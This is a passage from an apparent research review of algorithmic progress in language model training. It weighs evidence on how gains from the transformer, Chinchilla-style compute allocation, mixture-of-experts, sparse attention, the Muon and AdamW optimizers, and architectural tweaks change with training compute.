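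The measured gap also depends on how the LSTM was tuned. Gundlach and colleagues took most of its settings from a 2017 paper by Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, when LSTMs trained on small datasets and overfitting was a serious problem. The settings included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing dropout reduced the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted slope, the same improvement would otherwise take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole gap between the LSTM and the transformer at a loss of 5.3.

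The experimenters found this setting and corrected it. But if one inherited setting could matter that much, others might also be making the LSTM perform worse. One candidate is the span it learned over, since gradients passed back through only 32 tokens at a time, whereas the transformer could learn from all 128. A longer span might help the LSTM use distant tokens, which it seems to do badly.

If poor tuning of this kind hurts LSTMs equally at every size, it raises the whole LSTM line, which would inflate the gain at each scale without affecting how fast the gain grows. It would create a false difference in slope only if the settings suited large LSTMs worse than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately at each width but did not search the other settings in the same way.

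#### Short sequences

The experiment used passages of 128 tokens, whereas language models in practical use process passages thousands of tokens long. The short passages probably favour the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers only on later tokens. With longer passages, the transformer's advantage at a given scale would most likely be larger, at least until attention took up a significant share of the compute.

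The effect on the slope is harder to predict. If large transformers gain mainly by using distant text, short sequences would hide part of that gain, and the real slopes would differ by more than the experiment shows. But the slopes already differ clearly at 128 tokens, where no token is very distant, and this counts slightly against that explanation. The LSTM may lose information over a few dozen tokens, or something else about the architecture may be responsible, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

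#### How much the total can move

The fitted exponents have narrow confidence intervals, at most ±0.001, but an error of that size in the LSTM's exponent would change the gain at 1.3×10^22 FLOP by about a third. The intervals cover only the scatter of points around the fitted line. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the dataset.

They therefore varied the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25 per cent in each direction. When they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the 2023 total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they held the coefficient A fixed, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. The second range is less informative because A is the reducible loss that the formula predicts for a run of 1 FLOP, so holding it fixed while changing the slope also moves the line away from the measured losses.

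Even the narrower range spans a factor of about 74. At the low end, the listed improvements account for little of the 22,000x estimate, and at the high end they exceed it. The transformer and the corrected split of compute make up most of the total across the whole range. Varying the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 had a smaller effect.

A variation of 25 per cent may not be enough. In the speech experiments, the transformer's exponent was 18 per cent higher than the LSTM's, while in the text experiment the modern transformer's was 39 per cent higher. If text followed the ratio found in speech, a gain of 14x at 10^16 FLOP would grow to only about 170x by 1.3×10^22 FLOP, instead of 1,400x. Speech is a different task with a different measure of loss, so 170x is no better an estimate than 1,400x, but the difference shows how strongly the answer depends on a ratio that researchers have measured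 only in small models.

Translation results from 2017 offer a rough outside check on the formula above. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares the training compute of the systems in the paper that introduced the transformer. The smaller transformer used 3.3×10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as an earlier system that used 7.7×10^19, a gain of about 23x. The larger one used 2.3×10^19 FLOP and matched an earlier system that used 1.2×10^21, a gain of about 52x. At those two scales, the formula predicts gains of about 90x and 175x.

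The extrapolated gains are therefore three or four times too high for translation. Part of the discrepancy arises because the transformer's rivals in translation were stronger than a plain LSTM, and some already used attention. But the 52x comparison also favours the transformer, because the older system was an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose training compute is added together. The estimates for language modelling agree better. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of 77x at 2017 compute levels, and Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 60x for the same change.

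The transformer's advantage over the LSTM probably grew with compute. The transformer had a steeper slope in two experiments on different kinds of data, and the obvious fix to the LSTM made it worse. The size of the advantage in 2023 is much less certain. The measurements are compatible with both a hundredfold gain and a gain of several thousand times.

### The comparison is with an old LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out recurrent designs that came after the transformer, such as xLSTM, a reworked LSTM from 2024. They wanted to know what developers gained by abandoning the LSTMs available at the time, and an LSTM from before the transformer is the right baseline for that. Their exponent of 0.067 therefore describes that older LSTM, not all networks that read text in order.

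The transformer's advantage today depends on which baseline it is compared with. If a modern recurrent network had the same exponent as a transformer, the historical gain from replacing the old LSTM would be unchanged, but the transformer's advantage over the best available alternative would be a constant factor, perhaps a small one. Attention would then be one of several ways to get a steep slope, and something the newer designs share would explain the slope better than direct access to distant tokens.

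It would also change how much the world would have lost without the transformer. If nobody had invented it, developers with growing budgets would have had strong reasons to fix the LSTM, and they might have recovered much of the gain in another way. The 1,400x figure compares the transformer with an LSTM that researchers stopped improving, so it is closer to an upper limit on that loss than to an estimate of it.

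## Do compute allocation and mixture-of-experts models gain more with scale?

The total gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2023 includes a factor of 3.7 from dividing the same compute differently between model size and the amount of training text. This change required no new architecture.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND FLOP, so a budget of 10^21 FLOP can train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens, or a 10-billion-parameter one on about 17 billion. The best split lies between a model too small to make full use of the text and one so large that the budget covers too little text to set its parameters well. This split shifts as the budget grows.

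### Two rules for splitting a budget

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into larger models. If C is compute, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, which leaves the number of tokens to grow as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should both grow at about C^0.50, or 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test it.

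Both groups had trained transformers to predict text, so it wasn't obvious why they disagreed. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the difference to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's group left out the vocabulary table, which made up a large share of their small models. Suppose a model grows from 20 million parameters, half of them in the table, to 100 million, with 20 million in the table. The whole model grows fivefold, but the part outside the table grows eightfold, so an exponent fitted to that part comes out too high. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 Chinchilla study at small scale and counted parameters as Kaplan's group had, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

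Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 rule on two datasets and then corrected three faults in the original analysis. It had not correctly accounted for the compute used by the last layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. It had also used an unsuitable warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, and had not adjusted the optimizer's settings to the model's size. With these corrections, the results agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Faults like these can harm small runs more than large ones, since a warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run. They therefore change the slope of the trend line, and the error grows as the line is extended to larger compute budgets.

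### What the correction is worth

Gundlach and colleagues work out the gain from switching rules with algebra rather than experiments. They take Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula as true, insert the parameters and tokens that the 2020 rule prescribes for a budget C, and get a loss. They then calculate how much compute the best split would need to reach the same loss. Dividing C by that amount gives the gain:

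M(C) = 1.85×10^(−20) · C · (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

The first term in the brackets is the loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the loss from having too little text. The table gives the formula's value at four budgets, along with the two splits used to calculate it.

| Budget | Split under the 2020 rule | Best split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.7 million parameters, 960 million tokens | 10 million parameters, 170 million tokens | 2.6x |
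| 10^19 FLOP | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.0x |
| 1.3×10^22 FLOP | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7x |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18x |

The two rules nearly agree around 10^19 FLOP, so switching there gains nothing. Below that budget the 2020 rule makes models too small, and above it too large. At 10^24 FLOP it would produce a huge model that had read about one token for every nine parameters. The reducible loss would be 0.34, of which 0.31 comes from the shortage of text, whereas the best split gets it down to 0.22. (Gundlach and colleagues also offer a simpler power law for large budgets, but it ignores the first term and gives only about 9.5x at 10^24 FLOP.)

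The 2020 allocation rule has the wrong exponent, so the model size it recommends gets further from the best one as the compute budget rises. Correcting the rule therefore saves more compute at larger budgets, without any further invention. A developer who stayed at 10^19 FLOP would have gained nothing from the correction.

The calculation describes history only if developers followed the 2020 rule, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that the recipe behind many models is unclear. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did not follow the rule exactly. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3×10^23 FLOP. Under the 2020 rule, the same compute would have trained a model with about 510 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. By the same loss formula, GPT-3 used about 3 times as much compute as the best split would have needed to reach the same loss,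 while a model that followed the rule would have used about 11 times as much. If other developers also followed the rule only partly, the correction saved less compute in practice than the formula implies.

### How a mixture of experts works

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token uses all of these feed-forward parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces a feed-forward layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small network called a router. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring one or few. The layer then adds up their outputs, usually weighted by the scores.

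The compute per token depends on the active parameters, the ones the token passes through, but the model can store what it learns in all of its parameters. For example, Ling-mini-beta, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 17.5 billion parameters, of which about 0.85 billion are active for any one token. In each expert layer, a router sends each token to 12 of 384 experts, and one further expert processes every token.

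Routers are awkward to train because the choice of an expert is all-or-nothing, so ordinary training methods can't adjust it smoothly. Developers usually add a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly. Gundlach and colleagues cite these difficulties as their reason for assuming a flat 2x gain from the literature instead of testing MoE themselves.

### Shrinking or growing?

The first large study of the question found that the gain shrinks. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind, with up to 512 experts and three kinds of router. They fitted the loss L to the number of active parameters N and the number of experts E:

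log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

(The formula also adjusts E so that the benefit of adding experts levels off.) If c were zero, adding experts would cut the loss by the same fraction at every model size. The fitted c was positive for all three routers, so adding experts helps less as the model grows.

The coefficients for the best router, with 128 experts, imply that a model with 5 million active parameters performs like a dense model about ten times its size. The advantage falls to 3.8x at 1 billion active parameters and 1.6x at 100 billion, and disappears at 937 billion. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the size ratios are also compute ratios. The figures for 100 billion and 937 billion are extrapolations, since the largest models in the study had 200 billion parameters across all experts.

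Two years later, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, found the opposite, that the gain from MoE grows with scale. They varied the amount of training text with the compute budget, and they also varied the size of the experts. Earlier designs had made each expert as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced. They split each one into as many as 16 smaller experts and sent each token to proportionally more of them, which keeps the number of active parameters the same but allows more combinations of experts. With expert size, model size and training length all tuned to the budget, they estimate that an MoE model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much, and that the gain exceeds 40x beyond 10^25 FLOP.

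The 40x figure is a very long extrapolation from models with between 129 million and 3.7 billion total parameters. Based on its active parameters, the largest run appears to have used less than 10^20 FLOP. The published coefficients, which are rounded, also give smaller figures of about 19x at 2×10^20 FLOP and 28x at 5×10^25 FLOP.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, also find that the gain grows with compute, but they estimate a much smaller gain. At Ant Group, they trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, mostly on budgets between 10^18 and 3×10^20 FLOP. Their measure, "efficiency leverage", is the same as the compute-equivalent gain of MoE over a dense model. The gain was larger when a smaller share of the experts was active, and it rose with compute when that share was held constant. For a design with about 3 per cent of its experts active,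 they predict a gain of over 7x at 10^22 FLOP.

They checked the prediction by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense run used about seven times as much compute, and the two models' final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. This is good evidence for a gain of around 7x near 5×10^21 FLOP, but a comparison at one scale can't show whether the gain grows with scale.

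### The sign depends on what stays fixed

| Study | What stays the same as models grow | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 130 billion tokens of text, full-size experts | Shrinks from 10x to nothing |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 64 times the feed-forward parameters of a dense model | Grows from 20x at 10^20 FLOP to over 40x past 10^25 |
| Tian and colleagues | Share of experts active, size of experts | Grows to over 7x at 10^22 FLOP |
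| Gundlach and colleagues | (Assumed from the literature) | 2x throughout |

Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens. That is 26,000 tokens per active parameter for a model with 5 million of them, but only 1.3 for a model with 100 billion. The small model has far more text than it can make use of, so extra parameters help it a lot, while the large model has too little text for extra parameters to add much. The apparent effect of size is therefore at least partly an effect of running out of data. Clark and colleagues warned that their numbers held only for 130 billion tokens, and they expected the model size at which the gain vanishes to rise with more tokens.

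Tian and colleagues' own measurements support this explanation. For a given compute budget, the best MoE model used less compute per token and trained on more tokens than the best dense model, so a fixed dataset puts MoE at a disadvantage. In their final comparison, the dense model also improved faster at first, and the MoE model caught up later.

Krajewski and colleagues explain the earlier result in the same way, but their fitted formula doesn't reproduce it. With the training text fixed at 130 billion tokens, their published coefficients predict that the MoE model stays ahead at every size. Their fit and the 2022 fit therefore give different predictions for the same experiment, though only for models much larger than any either group trained.

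The gain from adding experts grows with scale in the later studies, which are the relevant ones for a developer who can always find more text. A developer who has used up the good text is closer to the situation that Clark and colleagues studied, and might find that adding experts helps less and less as its models get larger.

### How fast does the gain grow?

Forethought calls the MoE gain "strongly scale-dependent", citing the two later studies. In both, the gain grows with compute, but more slowly than the transformer's. Going from 20x to 40x over five powers of ten means growing about 15 per cent with each tenfold rise in compute. Tian and colleagues' fitted formula implies about 26 per cent if its logarithm of compute is to base 10, the reading that reproduces their 7x. The transformer's gain over the LSTM slightly more than doubled with each tenfold rise.

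The size of the gain is less certain than its growth with scale. At 10^20 FLOP, the 2024 study gives a gain of 20x, while the formula from Tian and colleagues gives about 4.5x. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the 2024 study's sparser design, where 1 in 64 experts was active by their count, compared with 1 in 32 in their own base design. They also suspect that tuning contributed. They fitted the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text processed per update) to each compute budget, whereas the 2024 study used the same training settings throughout. This would inflate the gain if those settings suited the MoE models better than the dense ones.

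They tuned their training settings on models with 7.8 per cent of experts active and checked them between 4.7 and 10.9 per cent, but the comparison included models with as little as 0.8 per cent active. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) finds that the best learning rate and batch size change systematically with the share of experts active. The sparsest models may therefore have run on poor settings, in which case their true gain is larger than measured.

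The assumption of a flat 2x gain may be right for the period it covers. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023, and the comparisons they collected mostly report gains of 2x or less. They note that newer recipes might depend on scale but leave them out as too recent. The assumption matters more for current trends. It is why progress measured against dense transformers came out at zero per cent a year. If the gain instead grew with compute as Tian and colleagues found, and budgets rose 4.1x a year, the same series of models would show progress of about 15 per cent a year with no change to the design.

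*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also gives theoretical reasons to expect a flat gain in some cases. It derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law rather than the exponents, which would give a parallel shift. Neither of the later experiments covers enough powers of ten to distinguish a small difference in exponent from a gain that rises for a while and then levels off.

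#### Costs that FLOP leave out

All of these gains are measured in arithmetic alone. An MoE model has to keep every expert in memory even though each token uses only a few, so Ling-mini-beta saves compute but stores nearly three times as many parameters as the dense model it matches. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) criticises existing scaling laws for ignoring such requirements, since a FLOP budget doesn't include the memory that extra experts take up. A developer short of memory would use fewer experts than the formulas recommend and get a smaller gain.

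The gain also varies by task, which a single figure based on loss doesn't show. Ling-mini-beta beat its dense counterpart by 16 points on a demanding programming test but lost by 12 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. Their average scores were nearly equal, at 45.5 and 44.0.

### Improvements on top of MoE

Several 2026 studies try to improve on a baseline MoE model. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) adds null experts, which do no computation, so that the model can use less compute on some tokens than on others. At equal compute, this lowered training loss, and more so in larger runs.

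*SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other groups, tests looping, in which each token passes through the middle half of the layers twice. It reports that looping saves 6.8 to 18 per cent of training compute (a compute-equivalent gain of 1.07x to 1.22x) and that the saving increases with scale, in models with up to 54 billion parameters, excluding the vocabulary table.

Looping is another case where the result depends on what the experimenters hold fixed. Many earlier tests kept the number of parameters constant and let the looped model use extra compute, which made looping look better than it was. A test on dense models kept the compute per token constant, but this left the looped model with fewer parameters, and it performed worse. The SMELT experiments closely matched the compute per token, the total parameters and the memory needed for earlier tokens, which was possible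 because adding experts restores the lost parameters with almost no extra compute. The looped models then performed better at every size tested. An improvement can therefore depend on an earlier one as well as on scale, since a developer without MoE might have tested looping fairly and rejected it.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention lets each token look at only some of the earlier tokens, such as the most recent few thousand. This reduces the computation spent comparing tokens, so its value depends on how much of the model's total computation those comparisons took up.

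By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, in a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, comparisons between tokens use as much compute as everything else once passages reach about 49,000 tokens. If the model trains on passages of 4,096 tokens, the comparisons take about 8 per cent of the compute, so even eliminating them without losing quality would give a gain of less than 1.1x. With passages of 128,000 tokens, the gain could be at most about 3.6x. If the model becomes four times as wide at the same passage length, that limit falls to about 1.7x, because the rest of the model's arithmetic grows faster than the comparisons.

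The possible gain from sparse attention shrinks as models get wider if passage length stays fixed. The gain has grown over time only to the extent that developers have trained on longer passages, which they can do at any budget. A researcher who plotted the gain against training compute without recording passage length could easily mistake this growth for an effect of scale.

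## Do better optimizers and small architectural changes help equally at every scale?

Improvements as large as the transformer are rare. Most research on training produces smaller ones, such as a new optimizer or a better position for a normalization step, which typically cut the compute needed by less than half.

### How SGD, AdamW and Muon work

After a model processes a batch of text, the training software calculates a gradient for each parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer uses these gradients to update the parameters. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by a distance proportional to its gradient. Developers usually add momentum, which averages recent gradients so that random differences between batches partly cancel out.

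SGD works poorly when gradients differ greatly in size between parameters. If one parameter's gradient is usually around 0.001 and another's is around 0.1, SGD moves the second a hundred times as far, and a learning rate that suits the first may make the second diverge. AdamW, which has long been the standard optimizer for language models, tracks the typical size of each parameter's gradients and divides by it, so both parameters move about equally far. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, a technique called weight decay.

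Muon updates a layer's parameters together, as a matrix, instead of one at a time. Their gradients also form a matrix, G, which can be written as a sum of separate patterns, G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the strength of each pattern. A few strong patterns usually dominate. Muon sets all the strengths to 1 and moves the layer by UVᵀ times the learning rate, so the layer also learns from the weak patterns. Two other recent optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP, also treat the gradients as a matrix.

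### From SGD to AdamW

Gundlach and colleagues found AdamW 1.67 times as efficient as SGD in a small transformer. They also trained transformers of increasing size with each optimizer and got nearly equal scaling slopes, so the gain looks about the same at every scale. The gain may also be smaller than 1.67 times, because a 2025 study they cite, by Srećković and colleagues, found very little difference between the two optimizers with well-chosen settings.

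But Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 passages, or about 16,000 tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on batches of 16 million tokens, according to the paper *Dion* (2025). Training on 15.6 trillion tokens took about a million steps, but would have taken about 950 million with batches of 16,000 tokens.

Training steps must run one after another, so a large run without AdamW might take too long to be useful, even if it needed only 1.67 times the arithmetic. AdamW's practical value can therefore grow with the size of the run while its compute-equivalent gain stays constant.

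### Does Muon's advantage shrink?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI made the best-known claim for Muon in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the claim as Muon being consistently about twice as fast as AdamW in models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *MuonAll* (2025) explains that Moonshot had added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates. Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, an MoE model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

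Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many such claims come from comparing a carefully tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore show a 2x gain over this baseline without beating a well-tuned AdamW.

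Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers separately on models with up to about 520 million parameters, adjusting one setting at a time until no change helped. They used the trends to choose settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They also varied the amount of training text from one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. By the usual estimate, these runs used about 2×10^18 to 1.4×10^21 FLOP.

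The best optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW in the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. If the advantage kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear at around 3 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite for the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale.

The ranking of optimizers also depended on the amount of training text. Muon did best with smaller amounts, but SOAP and another matrix-based optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times the usual amount. Moonshot's scaling comparison had used only the usual amount.

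#### Tuning for wider models

Qiu and colleagues suspected that the decline came from poor settings in the larger models. They worked out how the learning rate should change with a model's width from how much one update changes a layer's output.

Each of a layer's outputs is a sum over all its inputs. AdamW changes every weight by about the same amount, and these changes tend to push the output in the same direction, so an update to a layer with three times as many inputs changes the output about three times as much. AdamW's learning rate therefore has to be divided by three when the width triples. Muon's update has a fixed overall strength, so for a square matrix its learning rate should stay the same. If a developer applied AdamW's rule to Muon while widening a model from 512 to 1,536 units, Muon's learning rate would be a third of what it should be, and Muon would seem to lose its advantage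 as models grew.

The optimizers Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when researchers adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for width. Without these adjustments, the gain quickly vanished as the models grew. Reusing the settings from small models in large ones can therefore make a constant gain look like a shrinking one.

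This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Wen and colleagues did adjust their settings. But they found the smallest gain with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the one whose settings they had extrapolated. Moonshot's result is harder to explain this way, because Moonshot reported the largest gain of all even though, according to Qiu and colleagues, its rule for adjusting Muon to width was wrong. A weak AdamW baseline more likely explains that gain.

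The differences in loss behind these gains are tiny. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, which Qiu and colleagues use as an example, a gain of 1.4x corresponds to a loss about 1.7 per cent lower, and a gain of 1.1x to one about 0.5 per cent lower. The two careful studies therefore disagree by little more than 1 per cent of the loss, a difference that slightly worse tuning of either optimizer could easily produce.

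#### Larger runs and larger batches

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW in much larger runs, using two MoE models, one with 3 billion active parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 8 billion trained on 1 trillion. Training each model took about 5×10^22 FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW on benchmarks at ordinary batch sizes, and it continued to improve with larger batches while AdamW did not.

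So Muon doesn't start to do harm at 3 billion parameters, although simply extrapolating the decline would suggest that it does. But equal or better benchmark scores aren't enough to calculate a compute-equivalent gain, and these are consistent with either 1.1x or 1.4x.

| Study | Models compared | Muon's advantage over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters | About 2x throughout |
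| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | Falls from 1.3x–1.4x to 1.1x |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | About 1.4x throughout, if adjusted for width |
| *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* | 3 billion and 8 billion active | Equal or better benchmark scores |

The result for large batches may matter more to developers of large models. Larger batches let more chips work at once and reduce the number of sequential steps, so an optimizer that works well with them can shorten a large run by weeks without saving much arithmetic. The dependence on batch size also helps explain why another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues point out that the most thoroughly tuned experiments in that benchmark used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, whereas their own used at least 400,000. If small runs use small batches and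 large runs use large ones, Muon's advantage could grow with scale for that reason alone.

Muon also needs extra arithmetic to compute its updates, which Wen and colleagues put at under 10 per cent per step in a good implementation. *Dion* cites a theoretical estimate of 0.5 per cent for a run like Llama 3 405B, but adds that the software available in early 2025 repeated calculations on many chips, so the real overhead would have been higher. Muon has still been used in large runs, and Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model with a variant of it.

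### Could an optimizer change the slope?

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to think that Muon's advantage over SGD grows with the amount of training data. It analyses a simplified model that learns to associate inputs with outputs and finds that the loss falls faster under Muon as data increases. The paper reports the same pattern in a language model with about 100 million parameters, trained on up to 10 billion tokens. The experimenters kept the best result from seven learning rates for each amount of data. They then fitted a power law to the loss above its irreducible level, and the slope was steeper for Muon.

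The experiment held model size constant, so it measured how loss falls with data rather than with compute. It also compared Muon with SGD, which developers of large language models no longer use. It used batches of about a million tokens, but Gundlach and colleagues could hardly scale SGD at all beyond a batch size 64 times smaller. With small batches, they found no real difference in slope between SGD and AdamW. SGD's flatter slope in this experiment may therefore be partly due to the large batches.

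If Muon had a steeper slope than AdamW, its advantage should have grown with scale in the tests by Wen and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues. One group found that it shrank, and the other found that it stayed the same. An optimizer may well be able to change the slope, but these comparisons provide no evidence that replacing AdamW has done so.

### Small changes to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues also tested several changes made to the transformer after 2017. Rotary position encoding rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on its position, so a comparison between two tokens reflects the distance between them. Pre-normalization rescales numbers to a standard size before each part of a layer, whereas the original transformer did this after each part. SwiGLU changes the feed-forward layers so that one set of calculated values controls how much of another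 set passes through.

Reverting pre-normalization alone in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters multiplied the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by 1.87. Reverting only rotary encoding multiplied it by 1.44, and reverting only SwiGLU by 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate rises and falls during training, made less than 5 per cent difference.

Gundlach and colleagues did not run a separate scaling experiment for each component. They conclude that no single change affects the slope much, because the 2017-style transformer, which lacks all of them, has nearly the same slope as the modern one. This seems likely, but it doesn't necessarily follow, because one gain could grow with scale while another shrinks. Rotary encoding is a possible example, since they expect its benefit to depend on passage length but tested it only on passages of 128 tokens.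 Estimates of its gain from other studies range from 1.1x to 1.7x.

Taken at face value, the exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 mean that the combined gain grows by about 10 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute, so it would double over seven powers of ten. But the difference between the exponents is so small that it could easily come from imperfect tuning. The growth would also be small compared with the growth in the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

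### Do the gains multiply?

The three main gains multiply to about 3.15x, and the smaller ones bring the predicted total to 3.55x. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with the 2017-style one directly, they measured only 1.33x. They suggest that reverting one component of a modern transformer may do more damage than the component contributed to progress, because the other parts no longer fit it. Similarly, a Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in the original.

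Some improvements clearly do depend on others. Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, helps transformers, yet most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

The size of the overlap is much less certain than the two totals make it look. The 1.33x comes from lines fitted to runs of 10^16 FLOP and above, but the modern transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with only about 10^15 FLOP, so the calculation extends both lines below the data. Gundlach and colleagues note that individual training runs give 2.7x instead. The gains for single components also come from individual runs, so 2.7x is the fairer figure to compare with 3.55x. On that basis, overlap removes about a quarter of the predicted gain instead of more than 60 per cent.

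The same problem affects the larger gap, between the 21.7x gain predicted for the whole move from LSTM to modern transformer and the 7.9x measured. The prediction seems to multiply 3.55x by about 6x for the switch from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer, and that 6x also comes from the fitted lines. Individual runs imply only about 2.2x for that switch. Using individual runs throughout gives a predicted gain of about 7.8x and a measured gain of 5.9x, so the improvements still overlap, but far less than the original figures imply.

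The first version of *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found a slight effect in the other direction. It tested layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on graphics chips. Together they gave a gain of 3.0x to 3.1x, more than the 2.4x to 2.8x predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Neither study repeated the test over a wide range of scales, so they don't show whether overlap grows or shrinks in large runs.

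### Compute-dependent and compute-independent improvements

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls an improvement "compute-independent" if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and "compute-dependent" if it helps a lot at high compute but gives little benefit, or does harm, at low compute. The paper classifies layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention as compute-independent, and the transformer, MoE, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent.

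Neither class covers a gain that shrinks with scale, as Wen and colleagues report for Muon. The classification is also inconsistent for gains that are useful at small scale and grow with compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which describes the same research, counts an improvement as compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scale and "continue or accelerate" with more compute. By that definition, the transformer would be compute-independent, since it already beat the LSTM in the tiny runs of Gundlach and colleagues.

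The researchers tested their classification on nanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2, with models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Together, the compute-independent improvements gave a 3.5x gain in the smaller model but only 1.8x in the larger one. The 3.5x has become the paper's headline figure, but a gain that halves when the model roughly doubles in size isn't independent of scale by the paper's own definition. The researchers didn't always train the models to convergence, so the decline may be due more to the length of the runs than to the methods.

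The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model perform worse than the baseline and the larger one perform about the same, but the two models are too close in size to show how the trend would continue at larger scales.

#### The problem with multi-query attention

The first version of the paper tested only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention. One critic objected that a single example could hardly support a general claim about such methods. The critic also argued that the experiment measured the wrong thing, because multi-query attention is not meant to reduce loss.

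A transformer normally runs several attention calculations in parallel, and each stores its own information about every earlier token. Multi-query attention makes them share one set. This saves memory and speeds up text generation, because the model has to reread the stored information for every new token. In earlier measurements quoted in the paper, generating a token took 3.8 microseconds instead of 46, while training speed barely changed. We would therefore expect a training gain of about 1x, meaning almost no improvement, at any scale.

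Its real advantage, saving memory, does grow with model size and passage length. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts it among the methods that made long passages practical, though with some loss of quality that later designs mostly recovered. But an engineer can calculate the memory saving without training a large model, so this is poor evidence that researchers need large runs to discover such methods.

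The latest version of the paper adds a test of sparse attention, which broadens the evidence somewhat, though sparse attention is meant for much longer passages than small models usually train on. The paper also suggests that compute-dependent improvements all involve attention. MoE doesn't fit this pattern, because it doesn't change attention.

#### Faster training that looks less efficient

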